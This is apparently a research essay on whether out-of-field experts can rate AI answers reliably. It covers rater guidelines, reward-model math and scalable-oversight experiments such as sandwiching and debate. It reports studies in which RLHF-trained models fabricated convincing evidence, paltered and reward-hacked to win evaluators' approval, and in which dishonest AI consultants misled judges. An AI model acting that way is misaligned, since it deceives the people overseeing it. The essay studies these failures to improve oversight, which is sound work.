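Searching worked much better in a study of websites, but mainly for professional fact-checkers. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. The historians seemed likely to do well because judging documents is part of their work.

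In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two medical organizations. The American Academy of Pediatrics, with 64,000 members, is the world's largest professional organization of pediatricians. The American College of Pediatricians has an estimated 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. In another task, participants judged a website about the minimum wage. The site described its parent organization as a nonprofit that sponsored nonpartisan research, but a public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the parent organization.

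Wineburg and McGrew scored how well participants' conclusions described the organizations behind the sites.

| Website | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| American College of Pediatricians (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| American Academy of Pediatrics (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Minimum wage site (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The fact-checkers did better because they quickly left the page they were judging. They left the College's page after an average of 32 seconds, and one began searching for the organization after eight. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading because fact-checkers open new browser tabs alongside the original page to find out what others know about it.

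Most of the historians read the page itself more closely. Seven of the ten historians commented on the College's list of references and took it as a reason to trust the article. One said the references gave it "a kind of authoritative tone". Yet four of the ten references were to sources such as Yahoo blogs and an online dictionary. The historians' habit of examining sources had helped them notice the references, but they judged the references mostly by appearance.

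Pediatrics and wage policy were not the fact-checkers' specialties either, and seven of the ten had no degree beyond a bachelor's. Their checking skills still worked on these unfamiliar subjects, which is the clearest evidence here that expertise can protect outside the evaluator's own field. This doesn't mean that a fact-checker could replace a lawyer, because the task and its scoring rewarded finding out who was behind a website, which is close to what fact-checkers do every day.

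Two of the historians checked the sites much as the fact-checkers did, so a person's profession is only a rough guide to how they will check. Others tried to search but lacked the skill. One searched for the minimum wage site without putting its name in quotation marks, got a page of results from the organization she was investigating, and eventually returned to the original article.

The historians' comments suggest that surface cues influenced them, but Wineburg and McGrew did not show anyone the same article with and without a logo or references. The study therefore can't separate the effect of these cues from the effect of knowing too little about the organizations. Participants also judged whether a source was trustworthy, not whether a particular statement was true.

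The fact-checkers succeeded because journalists had already investigated the public relations firm, so someone who searched for it could find the answer in minutes. The GPQA outsiders failed on questions whose answers may not appear anywhere in a form that an outsider can recognize. Whether a rater can safely judge a claim outside her field therefore depends partly on the claim. The cardiologist could quickly find out that English law requires a written contract for the sale of a house, but she would have much more trouble checking how a court would interpret an ambiguous clause in the contract.

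Lateral reading also needs some adjustment for AI answers. Finding out who made a chatbot doesn't show whether a particular answer is right, so the rater has to look up each claim and open any sources the answer cites. Scientists in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues rarely checked citations unprompted, even when the answers were about their own papers, so people who know a subject don't automatically have the habit of checking sources.

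### Should experts stay in their own field?

Experts may carry their confidence into a new field more easily than their knowledge. The chemist and Nobel laureate Linus Pauling, for example, promoted the health benefits of vitamin C although medical experts denied them. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, call this epistemic trespassing because his expertise was in another field.

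In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) argues that trespassing on other fields is very common and that recognizing this should make people more modest. His argument rests largely on what he calls hybridized questions, which require evidence and skills from more than one field. A LessWrong post, *On "Epistemic Trespassing" and Intellectual Modesty*, gives the example of how best to move America's electricity grids to renewable energy. An engineer knows more about this than a layperson, but a good answer also requires climatology and other fields, so an engineer who relies on engineering alone is still trespassing.

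Many important questions span several fields, and few people are experts in all of them. People who answer such questions alone therefore usually lack some of the evidence or skills they need, and should be less confident than in their own field. They can still reach a reliable answer by working with experts from the other fields.

This argument is about how confident experts should be and does not measure how confident they are. Pauling is only one case, and experts who venture outside their field and turn out to be right make less memorable examples. Some evidence also points the other way. According to Ballantyne and Dunning, people who understood the scientific method trusted and deferred to scientific conclusions more than people who lacked basic knowledge of it. Atir and colleagues also found that overclaiming was specific to the subject, so false familiarity with one subject need not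 spread to others.

However, deference to other fields can make a scientist easier to mislead. She may be right to accept what experts in those fields have concluded, but an AI answer can sound like expert consensus where none exists, and she may defer to it because of its tone.

One defense of crossing fields against Ballantyne's argument is that trespassers may have the relevant skills and evidence. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think this is true more often than most philosophers have recognized, but not enough to justify trespassing. A justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which includes taking expert opinion and the state of the debate very seriously. By this standard, someone with the chemists' or engineers' general skills would still need to know which contract lawyers to listen to.

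In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who has the authority to assign a question to one group of experts. He also objects that Ballantyne neglects the possible benefits of crossing fields. Eriksson's experiment offers a small example of such a benefit, since the meaningless equation did not impress the scientists and engineers even though they were judging research outside their fields.

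An outsider can also sometimes find a problem without giving an opinion on the subject. Ballantyne discusses Socrates, who exposed Athenians' overconfidence partly by drawing out contradictions in what they said. Noticing that two statements are inconsistent may not require trespassing. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly distinguishes answering a question outside one's field from raising one. The cardiologist could point out that an answer calls a contract binding in one paragraph and unenforceable in the next, even if she can't say which is right. She couldn't report this on a rating form that offers only "true" and "false".

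### Knowing when not to judge

A rater who can neither judge a claim nor look it up could decline to rate it. Knowing when to decline is a separate skill, because she has to recognize which of her judgments are likely to be wrong.

Suppose the cardiologist would judge 60 out of 100 contract answers correctly. If she skips 40 at random, she will on average judge 36 of the remaining 60 correctly, which is still 60%. If she would have misjudged 30 of the 40 she skips, she will judge 50 of the remaining 60 correctly, or 83%. Her accuracy is higher in the second case because she has a better sense of what she doesn't know, not because she knows more law.

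There is little direct evidence on whether experts can sense the limits of their knowledge outside their field, and the indirect evidence is not encouraging. Five of the ten historians hesitated to say which pediatric organization was more reliable. Those who hesitated often said, wrongly, that both were reliable, so their hesitation was not always a sign of caution. In the study of teaching videos by Dong and colleagues, one rater had accepted an explanation of cell division despite admitting to lacking the knowledge to judge it, so evidently people can notice a gap in their knowledge without acting on it.

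Participants in Schunn and Anderson's experiment could decline to draw a conclusion about a theory. Two of the 30 undergraduates declined for both theories, but the published averages don't show how often the professors declined. Accepting a theory counted as 1, rejecting it as −1 and drawing no conclusion as 0, so an average near zero could mean that people abstained or that they disagreed. Similarly, the share of correct answers on GPQA doesn't show whether the outsiders knew when they were guessing.

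A confident tone could also affect which answers raters skip. If they choose which answers to skip the way people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment chose which to look up, they will mostly skip hedged answers and judge assertive ones. Letting raters abstain would then do little about confident errors, where abstention is most needed, even if they were honest about how unsure they felt.

An experiment could test whether experts know when to abstain outside their field by letting cardiologists and lawyers mark statements they can't judge, then asking for their best guess anyway. If they do know, they will be less accurate on the marked statements than on the rest. Comparing hedged and assertive versions of the same statements would show whether tone affects which ones they mark. If cardiologists mark fewer contract statements when the wording is assertive, but judge them no more accurately,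 the tone has only made them feel more able to judge.

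## What out-of-field ratings do to RLHF

Raters can't always skip answers they aren't able to judge. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on new rules for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm whose workers rate answers from Google's Gemini models. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the old guidelines told contractors to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". The new ones said, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were told to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if it was missing much of the information or had harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better.

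Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not "directly impact our algorithms" but help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters judge only the parts they understand. But the contractors' job included judging truthfulness, according to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. If Google's description is right, the ratings did not train Gemini directly, though such measurements can influence which version of a model a company keeps.

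Little seems to be public about how labs have assigned specialist prompts since then, perhaps because, as Lambert remarked, they treat preference data as a competitive advantage. It is easier to work out how training on out-of-field ratings would affect a model.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for turning choices between pairs into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

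P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives it 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If a share p of raters chose A, the best-fitting lead for A is ln(p / (1 − p)). The formula has no term for who made a choice or why, so a cardiologist's guess about a contract counts as much as a lawyer's considered judgment.

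Suppose every comparison pairs a true answer in hedged wording with a false one in assertive wording. In this invented example, in-field raters choose the true answer 80% of the time and out-of-field raters choose it 40% of the time. If 70% of the raters are out-of-field, the pool chooses the true answer 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52% of the time.

| Out-of-field share of the pool | Choices for the true answer | Lead of the true answer |
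|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 70% | 52% | 0.08 |
| 75% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 48% | −0.08 |
| 100% | 40% | −0.41 |

Raising the share of out-of-field raters from 70% to 80% changes the pool's choices by only four points, but it reverses which answer scores higher. The next stage of training can magnify this small difference. A common version of RLHF also penalizes the language model for moving away from its original behavior. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the original odds of writing A rather than B by e^(lead/β), where lead is A's score minus B's and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a model that was equally likely to write either answer would end up writing A, the true answer, 69% of the time with the 70% pool and 31% of the time with the 80% pool.

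Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and a real reward model learns from many kinds of pairs at once. It also has to generalize to new answers, and in doing so it may pick up on tone more easily than truth, which often isn't visible in the text.

### Ignorance or tone?

If out-of-field raters guessed, they would choose the truth 50% of the time, and a pool made up of 80% out-of-field raters would still choose it 56% of the time. Their guesses would add noise and weaken the reward for truth, but would not reverse it. The pool would favor the false answer only if something, such as that answer's confident tone, pulled raters towards it.

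Assertive wording doesn't have to have a stronger effect on raters outside their field. Suppose out-of-field raters would guess if both answers had the same tone, and assertive wording makes them choose the true answer 40% of the time instead of 50%. This is a shift of 0.41 on the scale of the scores. The same shift would take in-field raters from 86% to 80%. The invented figures are therefore what we would see if tone affected both groups equally and only their knowledge differed.

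Outside their field, experts have less knowledge to outweigh a confident tone, so their ratings can reward confident falsehoods even if they are no more easily swayed there. The third part of the claim therefore matters less for RLHF than it might seem.

The damage also depends on which answers sound confident. If tone again affected both groups equally, but the true answer were the assertive one, in-field raters would choose it 90% of the time and out-of-field raters 60%. A pool with 80% out-of-field raters would favor the truth by 66% to 34%. A developer could estimate the effects of truth and tone separately by collecting both pairs where the true answer is assertive and pairs where the false one is, but not by collecting only one kind.

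### Why more raters may not help

Asking more people is a natural response to unreliable ratings. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic researchers did something like this in their 2022 work on RLHF. They banned a few crowdworkers who provided very poor data but did not otherwise filter workers by agreement or other direct measures of quality. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

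A crowd can be wiser than its members if they make independent judgments and are each right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority worse. With five independent out-of-field raters who each choose the truth 40% of the time, the chance that at least three choose it is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 ≈ 0.32

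The majority vote of five out-of-field raters is right about 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single rater. With 101 out-of-field raters, it would be right about 2% of the time. The majority vote of five in-field raters would be right 94% of the time.

These figures assume that every pair is equally misleading. If out-of-field raters chose the truth 10% of the time on half of the pairs and 70% on the other half, they would still average 40%, but a majority of five would be right 42% of the time. Extra raters would correct many of the labels on the easier pairs but make the labels on the harder pairs almost always wrong.

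Agreement between raters is no safeguard either. Two out-of-field raters from the original example would both choose the false answer in 36% of cases and both choose the true one in 16%. If a developer kept only the answer pairs on which they agreed, the raters would have chosen the true answer in just 31% of them, but the dataset would look cleaner because of the high agreement.

### Does training make errors more convincing?

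Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the last step, from reward to behavior, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge answers produced before and after training. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program.

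The rewards approximated human approval. One reward model for the reading task learned from earlier human judgments of similar arguments, and another from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. Wen and colleagues had too little human data for programming. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

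After training, evaluators approved of the answers 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more correct. The table shows how often evaluators approved of wrong answers, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
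| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first reward model, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. They were choosing between two options, so they did worse than chance, like the out-of-field raters in the invented example.

Besides changing in tone, the trained models made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. A model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward seemed to be part of the problem.

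The evaluators whom the paper calls experts were experts in the task rather than the subject. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the passages. The readers had three minutes for each passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, so few could have read a whole one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. These students were working in their own field, so their result is another example of knowledgeable people being misled within their field. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different abilities, so the study can't show whether specialists would have been harder to mislead.

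The training itself is also in serious dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. The evaluators may still have made the mistakes that Wen and colleagues recorded, but it's doubtful that ordinary RLHF would have produced such misleading answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll add in a LessWrong post on the critique that they are not questioning the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

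*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating of 5, an increase of 48% from the baseline. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with technically true statements).

Weasel words make a claim vaguer, so a model that learns to please evaluators doesn't necessarily sound more confident. Paltering misleads with true statements, so a rater who checks each statement may find nothing false, even if she knows the subject well.

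### What specialists notice

Specialists could improve the ratings if they paid more attention to facts. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. Each expert compared pairs of long answers to questions in their own field and wrote a paragraph explaining each choice. Some pairs contained two human answers from Reddit, and others a human answer and one from GPT-3.

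Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 by crowdworkers from an earlier project. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. The experts also cited completeness as a decisive reason twice as often. Crowdworkers were more likely to base their choices on whether an answer was concise or specific, which they could judge without knowing the subject.

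This comparison overstates the effect of expertise. The two groups answered different questions, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long on average, which left more room to mention facts. A rater who mentions factuality may also still get the facts wrong. For both groups, the most common decisive reason was how easy an answer was to understand, so a specialist's preference is still partly a judgment of presentation.

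Specialists also often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues see this as a problem with asking for a single overall preference, because experts can recognize the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently.

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared specialists with a language model as judge. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of answers to 25 prompts from their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, once with ordinary instructions and once told to act as an expert in the field. Ten laypeople per field also took part. The table shows how often they agreed on which answer was better overall.

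| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Specialists with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists with GPT-4 acting as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Laypeople with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |
| Laypeople with GPT-4 acting as an expert | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4's preferences were closer to those of laypeople than to those of experts. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers train such models mainly on laypeople's preferences. If so, an AI judge could pass those preferences on to the next model. But the study did not test this explanation, and it measured agreement rather than accuracy. Every figure involving GPT-4 is a multiple of 4%, which is consistent with a count of 25 prompts, so the expert instructions may have changed the result for only one prompt in each field.

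The written explanations show more clearly what the specialists added. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told people what condition they probably had from a few nonspecific symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems and repeated details from the answers instead. It also tended to equate clarity with detail, while the specialists wanted simple language that wouldn't overwhelm a client. That preference doesn't come with expertise in general, since the experts in *Style Over Substance* favored long answers.

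Neither study had specialists rate answers outside their field. Szymanski and colleagues recruited both dietitians and psychologists, so they could have made much of this comparison by having each group rate answers to the other's prompts.

### Who counts as an expert?

"Expert ratings" can come from people with very different qualifications. Xu and colleagues required at least a bachelor's degree in the field and experience with its tasks, such as teaching. They paid experts $3.25 per question, and the experts said each question took 15 to 30 minutes, which works out to $6.50 to $13 an hour. The dietitians in the other study were registered and had almost ten years of experience on average, and the psychologists had about fifteen.

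"Domain experts" are sometimes experts in a different field from the text they rate. *Deep Academic Survey* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes survey articles, which summarize the research on a topic. Three evaluators, described in the main text as "domain experts", ranked its articles against those of other systems. All three were researchers in language technology and related areas of AI, but nine of the 30 topics, including the discovery of battery materials, were outside computer science.

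According to the appendix, "domain experts" does not mean a separate specialist for each topic, and the evaluators did not have to verify every technical claim. They ranked the articles on support from the literature, organization, quality of analysis, and completeness. An AI researcher can judge much of this in an article on batteries, but she may not notice if the article misreports a cited paper's findings.

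All three evaluators agreed on 63 of 72 comparisons, which shows that they applied similar standards. Their agreement gives little assurance that the chemistry in the battery articles was correct, because people with similar training may overlook the same mistakes. The system's articles also averaged 47 pages, against 14 for its simplest competitor. Completeness was one of the criteria, so length was to some extent a legitimate advantage, but the evaluators may also have taken it as a sign of quality in itself.

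### Getting the right person to rate

The most direct remedy is to match raters to prompts. In the invented pool with 80% out-of-field raters, a developer who used only the in-field ratings would keep 200 of 1,000 choices. About 160 of those 200 would favor the truth (80%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points), so the smaller set would be better than the full 1,000, which favor the falsehood overall.

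Even if out-of-field raters did slightly better than chance, matching raters to their fields could still be cheaper than adding more raters. If each out-of-field rater were right 55% of the time, a majority vote of about 70 of them would be as reliable as one in-field rater who is right 80% of the time.

Matching raters to prompts gets harder as the fields get narrower. Schunn and Anderson's comparison of memory researchers with other psychologists suggests that a broad label such as "psychologist" may not be enough, but narrow fields have few available raters. Xu and colleagues had only one expert each in law, chemistry and computing, so they couldn't measure agreement in those fields. The law expert preferred GPT-3's answer in 90% of comparisons, and there was no second lawyer to judge whether this was reasonable. Some prompts also belong to several fields, and a developer might have to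 divide each of these among specialists.

Letting raters skip prompts, as GlobalLogic once did, needs less planning. If half of the out-of-field raters in the invented pool skipped the pair, the share of raters choosing the true answer would rise from 48% to 53%, but the pair would get 40% fewer ratings. Raters would only need to know that the subject was outside their field, not which of their judgments were wrong. But a rater paid per completed task has a reason not to skip, and she may skip mostly hedged answers. If nobody else picks up the skipped prompts, the hardest subjects will also get the fewest ratings.

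A third possibility is to have raters score accuracy and style separately, which would make Google's instruction to rate the parts they understand easier to follow. A cardiologist could rate how well an answer about contracts is organized and mark its accuracy as "can't judge", and the developer would take accuracy ratings only from lawyers. Xu and colleagues also recommend rating qualities such as factuality and completeness separately, because a single overall score doesn't show what raters disagree about.

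Even when a form asks separate questions, a rater's answer to one may influence their answers to others. The experiment by Hosking and colleagues showed signs of this halo effect. Forms with more questions also take longer, and the developer must still decide how to weigh accuracy against clarity in the combined score. Of these options, accuracy ratings from matched raters seem the best use of scarce experts, because anyone can help with the rest.

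### Writing the expertise down

Experts can also write rules for other people to apply. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes how DeepMind researchers in 2022 asked raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice." A rater can often recognize financial advice without knowing whether it is good. Similarly, a lawyer could write that a correct answer about selling a house in England must mention a signed written contract, and the cardiologist could check for it. Such a rubric works best for errors the lawyer can foresee, and she would need to write new criteria for each new kind of question.

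*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI uses experts' decisions to build AI judges. It is a white paper in which the company tests its own method. Staff interview senior experts about how they evaluate AI answers and turn their reasoning into written standards. Other experts then label answers according to the standards, and engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the labels as well as it can. Candidates for the expert panels first complete exercises on cases with known scores and on ambiguous ones, so the company doesn't rely on credentials alone.

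In the first application, which covered news, experts sorted the sources cited in AI answers into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial, and marked outlets under state control. Two experts who had not written the standards agreed closely on the types (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement) and moderately on state control (0.69). These scores are higher than most of those Xu and colleagues found for overall preferences. The tasks and measures differ, but it makes sense that specific questions leave less room for disagreement.

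Goldfarb and colleagues compared their calibrated judge with two AI coding agents that wrote their own criteria without seeing the experts' labels. The calibrated judge's agreement with the experts about which sources were bad was 0.79, where 0 is chance, while the agents scored 0.03 and 0.30. The comparison gave the calibrated judge an advantage, because the experts' own categories defined "bad". Even the calibrated judge's rankings of whole responses by source quality correlated only loosely with the experts' rankings, at 0.37.

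Goldfarb and colleagues validated their judges for source quality and political neutrality, but factual accuracy is at an earlier stage because the hardest part, extracting each claim and checking it, is still missing. A good source doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an answer can cite a respected journal for something the article never said. Expert consensus can also be wrong, and a judge trained to reproduce it would repeat the error across every answer it scored.

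Automation doesn't remove the boundary between fields either. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that each new field needs its own experts and standards, and the interviews alone took several hundred hours across the fields covered so far. An automated judge that reproduces the decisions of news experts has not been tested on contract law.

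## What scalable-oversight experiments show about judges who lack the expertise

Matching raters to prompts works only if some human knows the answer. Researchers on scalable oversight ask how people could supervise a model when nobody knows the answer. To study this now, they usually have non-experts supervise a model and compare the results with what experts know. But the non-experts' disadvantage has been created differently across experiments, and a judge who hasn't read a document is in a different position from a cardiologist who has never studied law.

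### Sandwiching

The basic design, called sandwiching, comes from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who check the result only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. If a method repeatedly passes the experts' check, people have some reason to trust it on tasks that no expert can check.

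Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version, with answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions and could use a chatbot however they liked. One group answered exam questions, some at professional level, without the relevant specialist knowledge. The other group answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words and had only five minutes per question.

| | Exam questions (missing knowledge) | Stories (missing time) |
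|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 57% | 49% |
| Accuracy with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Average confidence alone | 54% | 38% |
| Average confidence with the chatbot | 80% | 75% |
| Calibration error alone | 6 points | 17 points |
| Calibration error with the chatbot | 12 points | 7 points |

The chatbot alone got at most 67% right on either task, so people and chatbot together did better than either did separately. With the chatbot's help, participants' calibration error (the average gap between how sure they were and how often they were right) fell when they lacked time but rose when they lacked knowledge.

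A likely reason is that the readers could check what the chatbot told them. They asked it for a quotation, then searched the story for the words. Participants with exam questions mostly had to question the chatbot further. Some asked about each answer option separately, clearing the chatbot's memory in between, and looked for contradictions. This can expose a guess but not an error that the chatbot makes every time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because the participants knew little about the subject and had few ways to check.

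The difference in calibration is only suggestive, because the results for each task come from four people. A fifth person in each group did so well working alone that the researchers excluded them. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which someone supervising a more capable model could not do.

### Debates about a hidden story

In a debate, two people or AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks one. Proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

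Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this with difficult questions about science fiction stories. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Only the debaters had read the story. They could show the judge short quotations, which the website highlighted so that she knew they were genuine. By the end of an average debate, she had seen 3.5% of the story.

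The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and there was no opponent to bring it up.

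When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, which is not a reliable difference. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it was the consultant, judges chose the right answer more often if it argued for the wrong one (87%) than if it argued for the right one (74%).

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from AI debaters on the same kind of story. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, then picked the one it rated most likely to persuade the judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies, and 60% when they had only the question and the two answers.

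Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI experts were, this time with language models as judges. The judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Optimizing a lone consultant for approval therefore had an effect similar to the one Wen and colleagues reported, in which evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained.

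### Debates about real science

Real specialist questions differ from questions about a story the judge hasn't read, which are a convenient substitute. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical of those views. GPT-4o argued from reference sources that the judges weren't given.

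Debates raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. In consultancies, where GPT-4o again argued for the wrong answer about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate was 15 percentage points among judges with mainstream views. Among skeptical judges it was about 5 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

In the consultancies, judges heard from a single persuasive adviser. Across the published results combined, they ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 84% of cases when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. These rates give a discrimination (d′) of about 0.7, with a strong lean towards accepting whatever the consultant argued. About half of the judges who started with the correct answer and met a consultant arguing against it switched to the wrong one.

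A consultant who is wrong half of the time is also a weak baseline. Michael and colleagues chose it as a worst-case version of RLHF. At the acceptance rates from the COVID-19 study, a consultant who was right more than about 70% of the time would have left judges more accurate than the debates did. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a more realistic baseline by letting people consult a model that wasn't forced to defend an assigned answer. In two studies, giving judges extra help had no overall advantage over this baseline. The researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten it.

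*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the debate experiment that comes closest to testing judges who lack a discipline's expertise. People judged ten scientific and technological discoveries that required domain expertise, chosen so that they wouldn't already know the answers. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 judgments) before the debates to 57.6% (53 of 92) afterwards (p = 0.028), so they were still wrong more than two times in five. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as a transfer of the benefit, but the increase is not evidence of transfer (p = 1.0).

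Missing expertise matters less when the judge is the authority on the answer. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert may know too little about software development to check a model's plan for a program, but the experiment measures success by how well the plan reflects what that person wanted. Likewise, a patient can tell her doctor what she hopes to get from a treatment without knowing whether the drug is safe. The cardiologist has no such authority over contract law, because the correct answer there doesn't depend on what the cardiologist wants.

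### Hidden information and missing disciplines

The table compares what judges lacked in these experiments and how accurate they were with and without help.

| Experiment | What the judges lacked | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debates between people about a story | The text | about 50% | 84% |
| Debates between AI systems about a story | The text | 60% | 88% |
| Timed reading with a chatbot | Time | 49% | 77% |
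| Exam questions with a chatbot | Subject knowledge | 57% | 75% |
| Debates about COVID-19 | Subject knowledge and sources | 63% | 70% |
| Debates about scientific discoveries | Domain expertise | 41% | 58% |

Help added 28 to 34 points when people lacked a text or the time to read it, and 7 to 18 points when they lacked knowledge. The experiments differ in too many other ways for this gap to prove much, but there is good reason to expect one.

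Someone who hasn't read a story still has the skills to understand it. If a debater shows her the sentence in which a character lies to his captain, she can see that he lied. But suppose two AI systems debate whether an exchange of emails binds someone to sell a house. One quotes a ruling that favors the buyer, and the other quotes a ruling that favors the seller. A cardiologist judging the debate can confirm that both quotations are genuine. To choose between them, she has to know which court's decision carries more weight, whether the facts were similar enough, and whether a later case changed the rule. The debaters can explain all this, but she still has to decide which of them to believe.

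Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which his answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. If the judge comes from another discipline, the debater may not need to invent anything, because he can quote a real ruling and misstate what follows from it.

Judges who can't see the story also know that they don't know the answer. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' sessions, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. People often have opinions about real questions, and when these are wrong, a debate has to correct the mistake as well as supply a fact. The judges of scientific discoveries began at 41%, and the skeptical and mainstream judges of COVID-19 claims had strong beliefs from the start.

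The success of judges who can't see a text therefore doesn't show that judges can succeed without knowing the field. Michael and colleagues describe their own experiment as testing only a limited notion of an expertise gap. The poor results of GPQA's participants from outside the field, who could search the web, also support this conclusion.

An experiment could separate the effect of lacking expertise from that of lacking access to the evidence by having two groups judge the same debates about a drug trial. Cardiologists would judge without seeing the trial report, while lawyers would have it open. If the cardiologists did better, knowing how to interpret evidence would matter more than having access to it. The groups could then swap roles for debates about a court ruling, to check whether cardiologists are simply better judges of debates.

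### Can debate make the question small enough?

Supporters of debate reply that the judge doesn't need to understand a whole specialist argument, because the debaters can break it into pieces. As *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes it, each debater keeps zooming in on individual flaws in the other's argument until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge directly.

Suppose an argument has twenty steps and an outsider judges each one correctly 95% of the time. If she checks them all and her errors are independent, she will get all twenty right only 36% of the time. In a debate, an honest opponent attacks the one step that is wrong, so she has to judge only that step and is right 95% of the time.

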